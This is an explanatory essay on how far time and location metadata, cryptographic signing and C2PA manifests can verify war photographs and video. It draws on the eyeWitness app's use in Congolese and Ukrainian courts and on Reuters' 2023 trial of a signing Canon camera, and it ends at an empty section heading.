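# Whether recorded time and location data can verify photographs and video from war zones

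## What a photograph's time and place record is, and what verifying it would mean

When someone takes a picture with a phone or digital camera, the device stores metadata with the image: the date and time, the make and model, the exposure settings and, on many phones, the coordinates. Newsrooms, human rights investigators and courts handle many photographs and videos from wars, often from places where they cannot send anyone, and metadata looks like an easy way to check them. Some cameras and phones now sign this metadata cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected. It is less clear whether metadata, signed or not, can establish that a picture shows what people say it shows, partly because of how false pictures of war usually come about.

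A misleading war photograph is usually a real picture posted with the wrong date or place. In September 2015 Andy Carvin, editor-in-chief of the news outlet Reported.ly, was searching social networks for images from Yemen, where Saudi aircraft were bombing several cities. He used SAM Desk, a tool that finds posts by their location, and it returned a tweet with a Yemeni geotag and a photograph of wrecked vehicles and buildings. A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online, traced the photograph to the "Highway of Death" of the first Gulf War, almost 25 years earlier. Carvin writes in First Draft's *Why geolocation isn’t always the best test of an image* that people pass such pictures around on WhatsApp until somebody saves one and uploads it to a public network. If that person's phone adds a location to posts, the old photograph is tagged with the uploader's location.

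This could have happened without any forgery. The coordinates may well have been correct, but they gave the location of the person tweeting, not of the camera. Professionals made the same mistake. Early in the Saudi campaign, Carvin recalled, a major international broadcaster ran a loop of images "geotagged" to Sana'a, the Yemeni capital, which his followers recognised as images from Gaza the year before.

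The best recent count covers the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. *Ballistic Fakes* (Yasur, Ram and Ring, 2025), a study for the Israel Internet Association, reviewed 534 fact-checks of false content about the war from 47 organisations around the world. In 76% of them, fact-checkers had found that the event happened at a different time than the post claimed, and in 63%, at a different place. AI-made material was involved in 20%. The categories overlap, since an old video of an Israeli strike in Lebanon, posted as an Iranian strike on Israel, is wrong about both time and place. Fact-checkers favour content that has gone viral, so these are shares of what they checked, not of everything people posted.

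Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *MMMMM*, used an AI model to sort 26,979 misleading image posts on X by how they misled. Giving the wrong time, place or event was not the most common method overall, but it was strongly over-represented in posts about armed conflict. The labels are imperfect (human judges accepted 79% of those they checked), but the pattern fits the Israeli count. People reuse some clips this way for years. Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026) traces a video of a 2015 warehouse fire in China, which people reposted with false captions after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, then as footage of Tel Aviv in October 2024 and March 2026.

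AI-made visuals are becoming a larger share of false war imagery. Hameleers (2025), in *The visual nature of information warfare*, examined 156 false narratives from the first six weeks of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and found fabricated or manipulated visuals in fewer than 5%, though he chose his cases for variety, not to be representative. By June 2025 the Israeli researchers found AI in 41% of the fact-checked still images, nearly as many as had the wrong date (47%). *Israel-Iran War* (2025), a brief from the European Digital Media Observatory's network of fact-checkers, ranks AI-made videos of that war first among the false stories circulating in the EU that month. By mid-November 2026, Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues (2026) had listed 169 false claims about that year's Iran war in *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center*, a running list by the company NewsGuard, and the claims had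 shifted from misused real pictures towards AI-made ones. They also note a growing number of claims that genuine footage is AI, which gives honest photographers a new reason to want a checkable record.

### Four questions inside "verified"

People use the word "verified" for several different findings, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together. It helps to ask separately:

- Is the file unaltered?
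- When was it made?
- Where was it made?
- Does the scene show what the caption claims?

A photograph or video can be unaltered and still be presented with the wrong time or place. In 2015, US Senator James Inhofe showed the Senate photographs of what he said were Russian tanks in Ukraine. Two of the three were news agency pictures from the Russo-Georgian war of 2008, according to Al Jazeera Journalism Review's *Digital Sherlocks*. In 2019, mainstream news outlets showed a video of supposed Turkish attacks in northern Syria that turned out to come from a gun range in Kentucky. Zarmsky, Koenig and McDermott (2024) use this case to explain the problem in *Open-source imagery is transforming investigations of international crimes*. They helped write a guide for judges on such material, and they treat source, place and time as separate inquiries with separate methods. They consider metadata one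 part of the analysis, because people can alter or delete it.

The caption is the hardest of the four, because its claim can be false even when the time and place are right. In March 2017 an American airstrike hit a religious complex near al-Jinah in northern Syria. The Pentagon released an aerial photograph of the site after the strike, described the building it had hit as a partly built meeting hall, and said it had deliberately spared the mosque at the edge of the picture. Al Jazeera Journalism Review reports that videos, satellite images and survivors' testimony strongly indicated that the building it hit was also a mosque. A perfect record of when and where the photograph was taken would not have shown what the building was. Yasur and colleagues found a false framing of this general kind in 71% of the checks, usually together with a wrong date or place.

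### How a device gets its time and place

Every camera and phone has an internal clock that runs on a small quartz crystal and typically drifts by up to a second or two a day. On many standalone cameras, the owner sets the clock by hand. If she enters the wrong date, or flies to another time zone and forgets to change the clock, the camera will record the wrong time until she corrects it. A phone normally corrects its own clock using the mobile network (which can also send the time zone), internet time servers or satellite signals. Its owner can usually turn this off and set the clock to any time she chooses.

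For its position a device relies first on satellite navigation, or GNSS, the general name for GPS, Galileo and similar systems. Each satellite broadcasts where it is and the exact moment of sending. The receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. The trouble is the receiver's own clock: an error of a millionth of a second puts the distance out by about 300 metres. So the receiver treats its clock error as one more unknown, alongside its three coordinates, and solves for all four with at least four satellites:

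$$d_i = \sqrt{(x-x_i)^2+(y-y_i)^2+(z-z_i)^2} + c\,b, \qquad i = 1,\dots,4$$

Here $d_i$ is the apparent distance to satellite $i$, $(x_i, y_i, z_i)$ is that satellite's position, $(x, y, z)$ is the receiver's, $c$ is the speed of light and $b$ is the clock error. The solution gives the place and the correct time, so false navigation signals, which are common in some war zones, can corrupt both.

Satellite signals are weak and mostly fail in cellars and deep inside buildings. A phone can then estimate its position by looking up the identifiers of nearby Wi-Fi routers in databases of router locations, which companies such as Apple and Google maintain. This can be accurate to within tens of metres in a city, but the database may be out of date if someone has moved a router to another town. Phones can use mobile phone masts in a similar way, but much less precisely, sometimes to no better than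 a few kilometres. Where the power is out, there may be no working routers or masts nearby, and the phone may have only an old position available.

The device then writes the time and any location it has into the image file, usually in a format called EXIF. In an example on FotoForensics, an image analysis website, the file from an HP camera has the entry "2007:05:28 12:56:08" with no time zone, which the site describes as common. Newer versions of EXIF have a field for the time zone, but not every device fills it in. Coordinates go into fields with "GPS" in their names even when the phone worked out its position from Wi-Fi, though an optional field can record the method. The coordinates give the camera's position, which may be kilometres from the subject if the photographer used a long lens.

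The time recorded by a camera or a platform can mislead if its time zone is missing. In September 2014 a video appeared on YouTube of a girl beneath the rubble of a building in Kafr Deryan, a village west of Aleppo. The American-led coalition had carried out its first airstrikes in Syria in the early hours of 23 September, but YouTube gave the upload date as 22 September, apparently too early for the video to show their effects. YouTube dated uploads by US Pacific time, however, and Al Jazeera Journalism Review explains that a tool from Amnesty International can recover the actual upload time, about six in the morning of 23 September in Syria. US Central Command had meanwhile concluded that the images attributed to the strikes came from earlier attacks by the Syrian government.

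EXIF has no protection against change. Many of its fields are plain text not covered by any cryptographic checksum, and FotoForensics warns that simple edits to them may leave no detectable trace. It also advises that deliberate deception is very uncommon, and that people who try it tend to overlook related fields or to alter the image itself by saving it again. That is reasonable advice about pictures in general, but it applies poorly to wars, where governments and armed groups have both the motive and the staff to falsify metadata carefully. Metadata can also be wrong by accident. If an editor pastes a new picture over an old one in Photoshop and saves it, the file can keep the old picture's metadata.

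Much more often, the metadata is gone. Facebook, Twitter (now X) and Imgur strip it from the pictures they host, according to the same site's undated guide, which is old enough to use Twitter's former name. The guide also says GPS data is rare in online pictures anyway, because many cameras have no receiver and many phone owners switch the feature off. Stripping explains much about the Yemen photograph. Once a file has passed through services that discard the camera's record, the only time and place attached to it are those of the latest post. An analyst can infer little from missing metadata except that some program probably resaved the file. She generally has to reach the person who holds the original to see the camera's own record.

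### From hash to manifest

Cryptographic signing is meant to make this record hard to change without anyone noticing. In an invented example, a photographer takes a picture of a burnt-out bus at 14:05 on 3 March, a few hours after an air strike. She set the camera's date one day behind when she last changed its battery, so the camera writes "2 March, 14:05" into the file, along with the correct coordinates.

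A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from a file. The common method SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, whatever the file's size, and changing a single pixel of the bus gives a completely different hash. No one knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. So if the photographer has a trustworthy copy of the hash, she can show that the file hasn't changed since the hash was made, but not what happened before then. Betts and Vazquez Llorente, writing when both worked for eyeWitness to Atrocities, an organisation that helps investigators use such footage, told activists choosing an app that a hash helps only if the app makes it at the moment of capture, because otherwise "You could have edited the media before generating the metadata!" They also asked who could have accessed the file or its metadata on the way to the recipient. Anyone who can change the picture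 can also compute a new hash for the changed version, so the hash needs protecting too.

A digital signature lets a stranger check whether a picture has changed since the camera signed it. The camera holds a secret key, and anyone may have the matching public key. In a toy version of the RSA method, suppose the hash of the bus picture is 5, the secret key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign, the camera raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. To check, a stranger raises 14 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash. If somebody had altered the picture so that its hash became 6, the check would still give 5, and the two would not match. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the secret key from the public one. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, and many devices instead use a method based on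 elliptic curves.

The stranger now knows that the holder of some key signed the picture, but not whose key it is. She can learn this from a certificate, a statement signed by an organisation she already trusts (a certificate authority) that the public key belongs to, say, a particular maker's cameras. The software that checks all this, called a validator, comes with a list of authorities it accepts. The name on the certificate is often the manufacturer's, so the photographer may not be named.

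Secret signing keys can be stolen. Suppose that in June someone extracts the key from a camera of the same model and starts signing whatever he likes. The maker can have the certificate revoked, meaning that the authority publishes a notice withdrawing its trust. A validator that checks for such notices will reject the thief's pictures, but one that doesn't check, or is offline, may go on accepting them. If the maker put the same key in every camera of that model, revocation also affects every honest owner. It also leaves the bus picture in question. Her signature is dated March, before the theft, but the thief could put the same date in a file.

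The solution is a trusted timestamp. When the photographer reaches a hotel with a connection, at 19:40 on 3 March, her software sends a hash of the signed record to an outside service. The service adds the time from its own clock, signs the hash and time together, and sends them back. It receives only the hash, not the photograph. Anyone can then verify that the signed record existed by 19:40 on 3 March, well before the theft. The timestamp gives only the latest time the picture could have been taken, so it doesn't show whether the picture was five hours or five years old when the hash arrived. If she had set her camera a day ahead, the record's date would be later than its timestamp, and a careful checker would notice the contradiction. Because her camera's clock is behind instead, the record shows no such contradiction.

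C2PA, an industry standard known to the public as Content Credentials, combines these parts in one attachment called a manifest. A manifest contains a set of statements (the capture time, the device, perhaps the coordinates, a list of edits), hashes that tie those statements to one another and to the image, and a signature covering all of this, with its certificate. It may also include a trusted timestamp. If a picture desk crops the photograph with software that supports the standard, the software adds a second manifest that refers back to the camera's. The manifest usually sits inside the image file, so the file's hash has to skip some bytes, known as the exclusion range, and those bytes can change without breaking the hash.

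IPTC, the news industry's standards body, promotes C2PA partly as a remedy for old footage under new captions. Its example is a ten-year-old video of electoral fraud in one country passed off as evidence about a current election in another. If the manifest is still attached, a reader can see the mismatch. IPTC also acknowledges that the data is stored in the file's metadata, "which makes it more vulnerable to removal", and that recognising a publisher's content in the wider news ecosystem needs the support of social media platforms. Its assurance that nobody can manipulate or replace the content without detection therefore holds only while the manifest stays attached, since an image without one is like nearly every other image online.

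The photograph of the bus would pass a validator even though its date is wrong. The hash matches, the signature is valid, the certificate comes from an authority on the list, and the timestamp is in order. But the signature shows only that a camera with this key signed the date "2 March" and that nobody has changed it since. The date itself came from a clock that a tired person set by hand. Anyone who wanted to deny the air strike could now cite a cryptographically sound record as evidence that the bus was already a wreck the day before.

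Signed coordinates have the same weakness, since the camera signs whatever position its receiver or the phone supplies. The signed image is only slightly more reliable, because a camera pointed at a good print will sign a photograph of the print. Researchers have obtained valid signatures on false images from one camera and on false coordinates from one phone. A caption such as "bus destroyed in this morning's strike" does not come from the camera. If the picture desk adds it in its own manifest, the agency is vouching for it, and a reader should trust it as much as she trusts the agency. To find the true date, an investigator would have to compare the camera's clock with a reliable one or find someone else's footage of the same bus.

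## The eyeWitness app in Congolese and Ukrainian courts

In November 2010 the British broadcaster Channel 4 obtained a video that appeared to show Sri Lankan soldiers executing Tamil prisoners. The Sri Lankan government dismissed it as a fake. The lawyers who examined the video's value as evidence included Mark Ellis, executive director of the International Bar Association (IBA), a worldwide body of lawyers and bar associations. Wendy Betts, who ran the resulting project, told Rambolamanana (2016), in *eyeWitness*, that this dispute gave the IBA the idea for a tool to make such images easier to verify and use in court.

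The IBA began work on the app in 2011 and put in a million dollars. In TRIAL International's *The smartphone app capturing the worst atrocities* (2019), Betts explained that the research took four years and included a good deal of case law on what different courts require before they admit a recording. The app, eyeWitness to Atrocities, came out for Android phones in June 2015. A notice on the law blog Opinio Juris, *New app facilitates evidence collection for atrocity crimes* (2015), said the app's metadata could verify where and when someone made a recording and confirm that nobody had edited it.

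### What the app records and where the file goes

eyeWitness does not check pictures that people already have. The user has to take the photograph or make the video or audio recording inside the app, which looks much like the phone's own camera. While it records, the app collects GPS coordinates, the date and time, data on the phone's movement, and the mobile phone masts and Wi-Fi networks nearby, according to IJNet's *How eyeWitness to Atrocities empowers journalists to record evidence of international crimes*. RELX's *eyeWitness to Atrocities App*, a page by the parent company of LexisNexis, the legal publisher that stores the files, adds Bluetooth signals to the list.

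Betts has said that the app takes both the time and the location from GPS. If so, it avoids the bus photographer's mistake, since it doesn't depend on a clock that somebody set by hand, but it still needs a genuine satellite signal. An investigator can also check the position against the masts and Wi-Fi networks, though this takes some work. *Making your metadata matter* (2020), advice from WITNESS, an organisation that helps people film human rights abuses, explains that a phone identifies a mast only by a set of codes, which someone has to look up in a database to find a location.

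The app also computes a hash at the moment of capture. When the user uploads the file, the system computes a second hash and compares the two. A match confirms that nobody has tampered with the content in between, according to the International Bar Association's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities marks ten years of capturing evidence* (2025). (A law journal article, Kelley (2024), in *Challenges in Collecting and Admitting Open-Source and User-Generated Evidence of Atrocity Crimes*, has the app deriving the hash from the pixel count. That would be a poor check, since full-size photographs from one phone normally all have the same number of pixels. The IBA's account, in which the hash represents the file's data, is more plausible.)

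Until the upload, eyeWitness relies on encryption to keep anyone from changing the file or replacing its hash. The app stores the file, hash and metadata in its own gallery, separate from the phone's ordinary pictures. The IBA does not describe a digital signature like those some cameras now add. The file's integrity therefore depends on the app and the phone being sound until the upload, which may take weeks where there is no connection.

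The evidence is much stronger after the upload, because the file is out of the user's reach. LexisNexis holds it in encrypted storage, and the system logs who opens it and when. This log is the main part of the chain of custody, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. Courts want this history because someone could have swapped or changed the evidence during a gap. The file's arrival on the server also sets a latest possible date for it, much as a trusted timestamp does. The app then removes the metadata from the copy on the phone, one of several features meant to protect people who film, according to *eyeWitness app launches to verify atrocity crimes* on the trade site Journalism.co.uk.

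The app does not let users import files, because it would attach the phone's current time and position to an image of unknown age. If someone imported the "Highway of Death" photograph that Carvin found with a Yemeni geotag, the app would give it a hash, an unbroken custody log and the importer's coordinates. The app also prohibits editing, because even a harmless crop would change the hash.

Outsiders have to take much of how the eyeWitness app works on trust because its code is closed-source, according to *eyeWitness to Atrocities*, an entry in a directory of documentation tools. Lawyers who worked on the app's first criminal case write in Just Security's *Incorporating Digital Technology in the Investigation of International Crimes* that any party in a trial may ask for documents explaining how the software works, and that failing to supply them may jeopardise admissibility. They add that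 the accused needs someone able to question such evidence but may not have access to anyone with the knowledge to do so.

### The Bukavu trial

In May 2012, fighters of the FDLR, a rebel group that Rwandan Hutu refugees founded in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, attacked two villages in South Kivu. They accused the villagers of supporting a rival militia. The fighters killed 14 people at Lumenje around 5 May and some 30 at Kamananga nine days later, and looted and burned houses, according to the JusticeInfo article *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time*. *Kamananga and Lumenje* (2019), by TRIAL International, the Swiss organisation that supported the victims, puts the death toll at 48.

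Two FDLR commanders, Gilbert Ndayambaje (known as Rafiki Castro) and Evariste Nizeyimana (known as Kizito), went on trial before a military tribunal in August 2018. The tribunal sat at Kalehe, near the villages, until 6 September and gave its verdict in Bukavu on 21 September. It convicted both men of murder and torture as crimes against humanity and of looting and burning as war crimes, and sentenced them to life in prison. It also awarded the victims compensation of $5,000 for arson, $10,000 for looting, $15,000 for torture and $25,000 for murder, though JusticeInfo notes that victims in Congo often never receive such money.

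This was the first time any court had admitted footage from eyeWitness. The app did not exist until three years after the massacres, so it could not have recorded them. In July 2017 one of the victims' lawyers used it to film evidence of mass graves during a fact-finding mission to the villages. The court saw an extract, according to WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo*. JusticeInfo's later article *Mass atrocities?* also describes the footage as a record of the lawyers' visit to a mass grave site.

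The metadata could show that somebody filmed this ground at certain coordinates in July 2017, and the hash and custody log could show that the court was watching the same recording. The coordinates had some value because eastern Congo has seen many massacres, and without them the defence could have suggested that the graves were somewhere else. But a perfect record of a day in 2017 can't show that a grave dates from 2012, who is buried in it, who killed them or who gave the orders. Even to establish that the disturbed earth is a grave, the court needs either an excavation or testimony from people who know the place.

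According to Chiara Gabriele of TRIAL International, quoted in the SciDev.Net news article *Digital evidence opens doors to human rights probes* (2019), the footage helped the judges grasp how serious the case was. She said it also helped prove some legal points, such as the extent of the graves, which the court could not visit for security reasons. The footage therefore had a modest role, closer to that of a site visit than to eyewitness testimony.

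Debevoise & Plimpton's *Pro Bono Project Leads to Crimes Against Humanity Ruling in the DRC* (2018), an announcement by a law firm that reviews footage for eyeWitness, goes further and calls the video "central to the convictions". Betts was more careful a year later. She told TRIAL International that audiovisual material "cannot stand alone in a trial" and has to complement testimony and documents, though she thought it could be a game-changer when it did. The lawyers writing for Just Security agree that photographs and video alone will never be enough, because a charge of crimes against humanity also requires proof of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, which a film of one burial site can't supply. Nearly everyone who has described the footage's effect worked on the case or supported it, so Betts's and Gabriele's cautious assessments deserve more weight than the law firm's.

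The footage's effect on judges is another reason for caution. Guy Mushiata of TRIAL International recalled that the atmosphere in the courtroom "switched dramatically" when the footage came on. Kelley describes research in which judges were more likely to think a recorded confession voluntary when the camera focused on the accused, and were as susceptible to this as anybody else. Pictures of graves can influence a court's view of guilt although they contain no evidence about who is guilty, and verified metadata may make them even more persuasive. Nothing published suggests that this happened in Bukavu, but it is a risk when a court is told that footage is "verified" and doesn't ask which claims about it were checked.

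### Four cases in Kharkiv

By mid-2025, people had made more than 85,000 recordings with the app, more than 55,000 of them in Ukraine. The International Bar Association's *Ukrainian court cases rely on footage captured with the IBA-founded eyeWitness* (2025) reports that the app's footage had supported four cases in Kharkiv courts. The courts heard them in 2022, according to the IBA's anniversary statement. Three were claims in the commercial court for damage to non-residential property. In the fourth, a business challenged a tax decision in the district administrative court, arguing that it couldn't file on time because bombing had wrecked its office and destroyed financial documents and computers.

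The International Bar Association (IBA) says the footage met the criteria for admission and strengthened the cases, but it doesn't name the parties or quote the judges, so it is hard to tell how much the footage counted. The footage would naturally serve as evidence of the buildings' condition. In a compensation claim, though, a Ukrainian court first asks whether the claimant owned the property, as the IBA's *Evidencing damage caused by modern warfare* explains, and a photograph can't settle that. In the tax case, pictures of a ruined office make the excuse for the delay believable, but they don't show which files were there or whether losing them caused the delay.

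A later case better shows how these courts reason, though eyeWitness seems to have played no part in it. The Eastern Commercial Court of Appeal (2026), in its *Analysis of court practice* on disputes arising from the war, describes a claim by the company Agat, which owned a site in Balakliia, a Kharkiv-region town that Russia occupied from March to September 2022. In May 2024 the Kharkiv regional commercial court refused the claim because Agat had no official damage report, fire report, police certificate or similar document. In September the appeal court reversed this and awarded the full sum, 29,054,100 hryvnias, or about $794,000.

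The appeal judges relied on press reports, photographs of the buildings and a valuer's report. They treated the shelling and occupation of Balakliia as common knowledge that needed no proof, and thought the look of the damage pointed to artillery or rockets. The review's account of their reasoning does not mention metadata. Ukrainian law presumes that whoever caused the damage was at fault, and Russia offered no evidence of any other cause.

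Russia is typically absent from these hearings. It sent nobody when the Kyiv region commercial court (2025) ruled on a trading company's claim on 14 October 2025, nor when the Dnipropetrovsk region commercial court (2026) decided a repair works' claim for 35 million hryvnias on 15 January 2026. A defendant with something to lose would ask where the coordinates came from, who had held the phone and whether an earlier strike had done the damage. If Russia was also absent from the Kharkiv cases, the courts' acceptance of eyeWitness footage is weak evidence that it would stand up to a determined challenge. Since ordinary photographs satisfied the appeal court in Agat's case, the app's extra security may not have made much difference to the outcome.

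### "Cannot be faked"

The app's supporters have made much stronger claims for it than these cases support. The Law Society of Ireland's *IBA-backed app helps document war crimes* (2021) reported the IBA's claim that questions about location, date, time, authenticity and custody could be answered "with certainty". In 2025 Jaime Carey, the IBA's president, spoke of evidence that "cannot be altered or challenged". Dmytro Hladkyi, who represents eyeWitness in Ukraine, made the strongest claim in Media Center Ukraine's *EyeWitness app converts on-the-ground testimonies into legal evidence of russian war crimes* (2025), saying that the materials "cannot be faked".

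Hladkyi is close to right if "faked" means altered after the file reached the server. Someone would have to get past the encryption and the access log, and the altered file would no longer match its original hash. The claim is weaker for time and place, because the app records what the phone's sensors supply. Just Security's lawyers warn that some documentation apps capture inaccurate or inconsistent data. The claim is wrong about the scene in front of the lens. Like a signing camera, the app cannot tell a staged event from a real one, and a certified recording of a staged scene might do more harm than an ordinary one.

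Carey's "or challenged" is stranger coming from a lawyer, since opposing counsel can challenge any exhibit and a court decides whether a recording counts as evidence. According to the Media Center page, recordings even receive legal evidentiary status "immediately", which no app can grant. Betts told WITNESS only that the app captures information to verify when and where someone took the footage and to confirm that nobody has altered it. She addressed three of the four questions involved in verifying footage, but not whether the scene shows what the caption claims.

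Kelley discusses two videos from the war in Ukraine that show why the difference between an unaltered video and a truthful one matters. In March 2023 Russian media and the Russian foreign ministry circulated a video of what they said were Ukrainian soldiers harassing a Russian-speaking woman. The investigative group Bellingcat found no sign of editing. But the scenery placed the video deep in territory that Russian forces had controlled since 2014, where Ukraine had no troops, so it was probably staged, which a check for tampering would not have caught. The other video, from just before the invasion of February 2022, purported to show saboteurs attacking a chlorine facility. Its metadata showed that someone had added the sound of gunfire and explosions from a YouTube video of a Finnish firing range, posted in 2010. Metadata is often more useful for catching a careless forger than for proving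 that a recording is true.

### How international criminal courts weigh metadata

Lawyers distinguish authenticity from reliability. In Kelley's account, evidence is authentic if nobody has altered it since its creation, and reliable if it is what it claims to be. The soldiers' video was authentic but unreliable. Support for either quality can come from inside the file, in metadata such as a time and coordinates, or from outside it, from the person who filmed, other witnesses or other records of the same event. International tribunals have generally preferred outside support. In one case at the Rwanda tribunal, a radio broadcast from the time corroborated a video. Kelley thinks better technology may lead judges to give more weight to evidence inside the file.

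In a mock trial described in notes from the Wayamo Foundation (2024), the evidence comes in the usual order. A humanitarian worker first testifies that he took a photograph of mass graves, and the metadata then "further authenticates" it by date. The photograph is given great weight, but mainly because the man who took it is there to answer questions.

In August 2017 the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, for murder as a war crime. The charges rested mainly on seven social media videos of separate incidents, and a second warrant the following year added an eighth. It was the first time the court had relied predominantly on such material to bring charges. A warrant requires only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the person committed the crime, while a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Gunmen killed al-Werfalli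 in Benghazi in March 2021, before he could be tried, so no trial judge had to decide whether the videos were enough to convict him.

An app like eyeWitness would not have helped much with those videos. Kelley suggests that people may record such killings to intimidate their opponents, and someone filming for that reason is unlikely to use software built for prosecutors. This limits the app's usefulness more than any weakness in its cryptography. In Bukavu it recorded graves five years after the killings, and the Kharkiv cases concerned damage that was already done. Footage of the crime itself will often come from a bystander's ordinary camera or from the perpetrators, and the camera's metadata is usually lost when the footage passes through a social network.

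The Berkeley Protocol gives investigators standards for finding, preserving, verifying and analysing information that is publicly available online. The UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, first published it in 2020. It treats metadata as one part of a technical check that should accompany checks on the source and the content. The protocol is guidance that judges are free to ignore. Ukraine had a translation in 2022, and its then Prosecutor General said that her office used the protocol in collecting evidence. Recordings that go straight from a phone to eyeWitness's server fall outside the protocol's definition of open-source information because the public can't see them, but they raise the same questions about source and content.

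At the ICC trial of Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire, prosecutors submitted a video along with a witness who claimed to know its origin. The video turned out to have been filmed in Kenya years earlier. Tribunals prefer outside evidence such as witness testimony, but in this case it failed, and a trustworthy record of the coordinates would have exposed the mistake at once.

Even so, the court has said little about how much weight such a record carries. In the case of Ahmad al-Mahdi, who destroyed heritage sites in Mali, prosecutors used a geolocation report to establish where the sites were. The defence agreed to admit it, so the judges never had to rule on it. In the later case of Al Hassan, the judges admitted 63 items of open-source evidence over the defence's objection that they were "anonymous hearsay", and left their relevance and weight to be decided at the verdict.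 Kelley describes this as the court's usual practice, and notes that a party may not learn how much a given item counted even from the judgment.

Betts has suggested that courts might treat the app itself as a witness to the authenticity of what it records. Kelley sees an advantage in this, because people who film could then stay out of court, and often out of danger. But a defence lawyer can't cross-examine an app, so she would have to question the people who built it and run its servers. To do that properly, she would need to know how the software works.

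## Reuters and Canon's signing camera in eastern Ukraine, 2023

eyeWitness works only on phones, and news photographers mostly use cameras. In March and April 2023 the Reuters photojournalist Violeta Santos Moura photographed the damage from Russian attacks along the front in eastern Ukraine with a prototype Canon EOS R3, one of six, which signed each picture as she took it. Reuters and Canon ran the trial with Starling Lab, an academic group at Stanford and the University of Southern California that works on cryptographic records for journalism and human rights. Reuters' *Preserving trust in photojournalism through authentication technology* gives two aims. The first was to keep an unbroken record of a picture from the camera to publication, and the second was to find out whether the technology would work on the agency's picture desk.

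### Earlier trials with a phone attached

Reuters and Starling had begun with a clumsier system. For 78 days during the transition from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, photographers connected their cameras by Wi-Fi to phones, which secured the record. *78 Days* (Dotan and Philips, 2021) presents the results as a prototype archive. *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire* (Simon), Starling's account of the later Ukrainian trial, reports that the connection was hard to set up, that crowded radio bands interfered with it, and that cameras couldn't upload pictures while connected to the phones. Starling also had no automatic way to follow a picture's metadata through the newsroom's software. A trial in Hong Kong in December 2022 still paired Canon cameras with an HTC phone (Starling Lab, *Authenticating Election Coverage in Hong Kong*).

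Canon, Reuters and Starling spent three years developing firmware (a camera's built-in software) that could sign photographs without a phone. Dan Boneh, a cryptographer at Stanford, advised them.

### One photograph's route to publication

Canon wrote a different secret key into each camera at the factory. When Moura pressed the shutter, the camera computed a single hash from the pixels and the EXIF data, including the time, date and location. It signed the hash with its key and added the signature to the end of the JPEG file before saving the file to the memory card. Because one hash covered both the pixels and the EXIF data, nobody could attach the signed coordinates of one picture to another.

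It is less clear how well the camera protected its key. Simon describes a key in the firmware and a "firmware software signature", while Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture*, a summary of several projects, describes secure hardware from which nobody can extract the key. Simon's account is more specific, and if it is right, the key was less well protected than the summary suggests. That hardly mattered with six cameras in known hands, but it would matter a great deal in a camera that anyone could buy and take apart.

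The camera then sent the file over Wi-Fi to FotoWare, the system Reuters' picture desk uses to receive and manage photographs. An automatic alert went to Starling's server, which immediately downloaded a copy and checked the signature against the camera's public key.

Starling stored an encrypted copy of the original on networks that spread files over many computers, and registered it on several public ledgers. Many independent computers keep each ledger's list of entries, which makes old entries very hard to rewrite. One registration used a service called OpenTimestamps to tie the picture to the Bitcoin ledger. This serves the same purpose as a trusted timestamp but doesn't require trusting one company.

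Photo editors routinely crop pictures, correct exposure and colour, and add captions, copyright lines and location data. News organisations regard these edits as honest, but each one changes the file's hash, so almost every picture in a newspaper would fail a check against the camera's signature alone. Starling calls this the problem of permissible edits and addressed it by logging each edit. Whenever someone saved a change, Starling's software added an entry to a C2PA manifest and a record to a private database, with a hash of the record on Hedera, a public ledger. Reuters could keep the details private and still show later that nobody had rewritten the log.

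A log shows what was edited, but someone still has to judge whether the edit was fair. Simon writes that routine adjustments "do not alter the factual truth of the scene". That is usually right, but a crop can remove the one person who changes the scene's meaning, and a reader would need the original as well as the log to judge it. Editors can also add location data, so a published picture may have one location from the camera and another from an editor. Readers need to know which one they are looking at.

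The published JPEG contained the original time, date and location, the edit history and the ledger registration in C2PA form. Reuters told readers that they could check a picture found anywhere by comparing its hash with the one on the public ledger, and that a mismatch meant the picture had changed since publication. This is correct, but social networks usually shrink and resave pictures, so a genuine Reuters photograph copied from one of them would normally fail the check.

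### What went wrong

Hashing and signing slowed the camera down. Reuters reports that this made it harder for Moura to get the best pictures while coping with a war zone, though it gives no figure for the delay. The system also did not support video or burst mode, in which a photographer holds the shutter down to take many frames a second. These are serious gaps for war reporting, where a photographer may have one chance to catch an explosion and much of the disputed material is video. Simon says that signing the much larger video files would need further engineering.

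A worse problem arose at the picture desk, where FotoWare's software automatically copied each incoming photograph's EXIF data into a second metadata format, added a new timestamp and saved both to the file. This changed the hash before any editor had touched the picture, and broke any C2PA record it carried. The software also overwrote the previous version each time somebody saved a change, and kept no history. Reuters calls the automatic changes "minor", and for ordinary purposes they were, but a harmless change alters a file's hash just as a forgery does.

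FotoWare developed a procedure that continued the record by sending the altered file back through Starling's system to be signed again. The camera's signature covers the original file, so it can't match the pixels of a cropped or recoloured version. A reader who has only the published picture therefore has to trust that Starling's server checked the original properly and recorded every later step.

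There were smaller failures too. Photoshop couldn't add C2PA data and export its log of changes at the same time. The website for checking C2PA records misread large numbers until Adobe helped fix it. A public tool for using the Hedera ledger stopped working without warning, and the engineers had to switch to others. This last failure matters for evidence a court may want in twenty years, because a ledger entry is of little use if nobody maintains software to read it.

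Reuters concluded that the effect on delivery speed was "significant" and that making it acceptable to breaking-news customers would take much more work. The result on the second aim was therefore mixed at best. Thomson Reuters gave a more positive account in its press announcement of 30 August, *Reuters new proof of concept employs authentication system* (2023), saying that the agency had "successfully integrated" Starling's framework into its picture desk.

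For safety, the partners published only two of the photographs with their records and sealed the rest of the contextual metadata. This was sensible because coordinates can endanger the photographer and the people in a picture. But outsiders can examine only those two examples and have to rely on Reuters, Canon and Starling for everything else.

### What the trial showed about time and place

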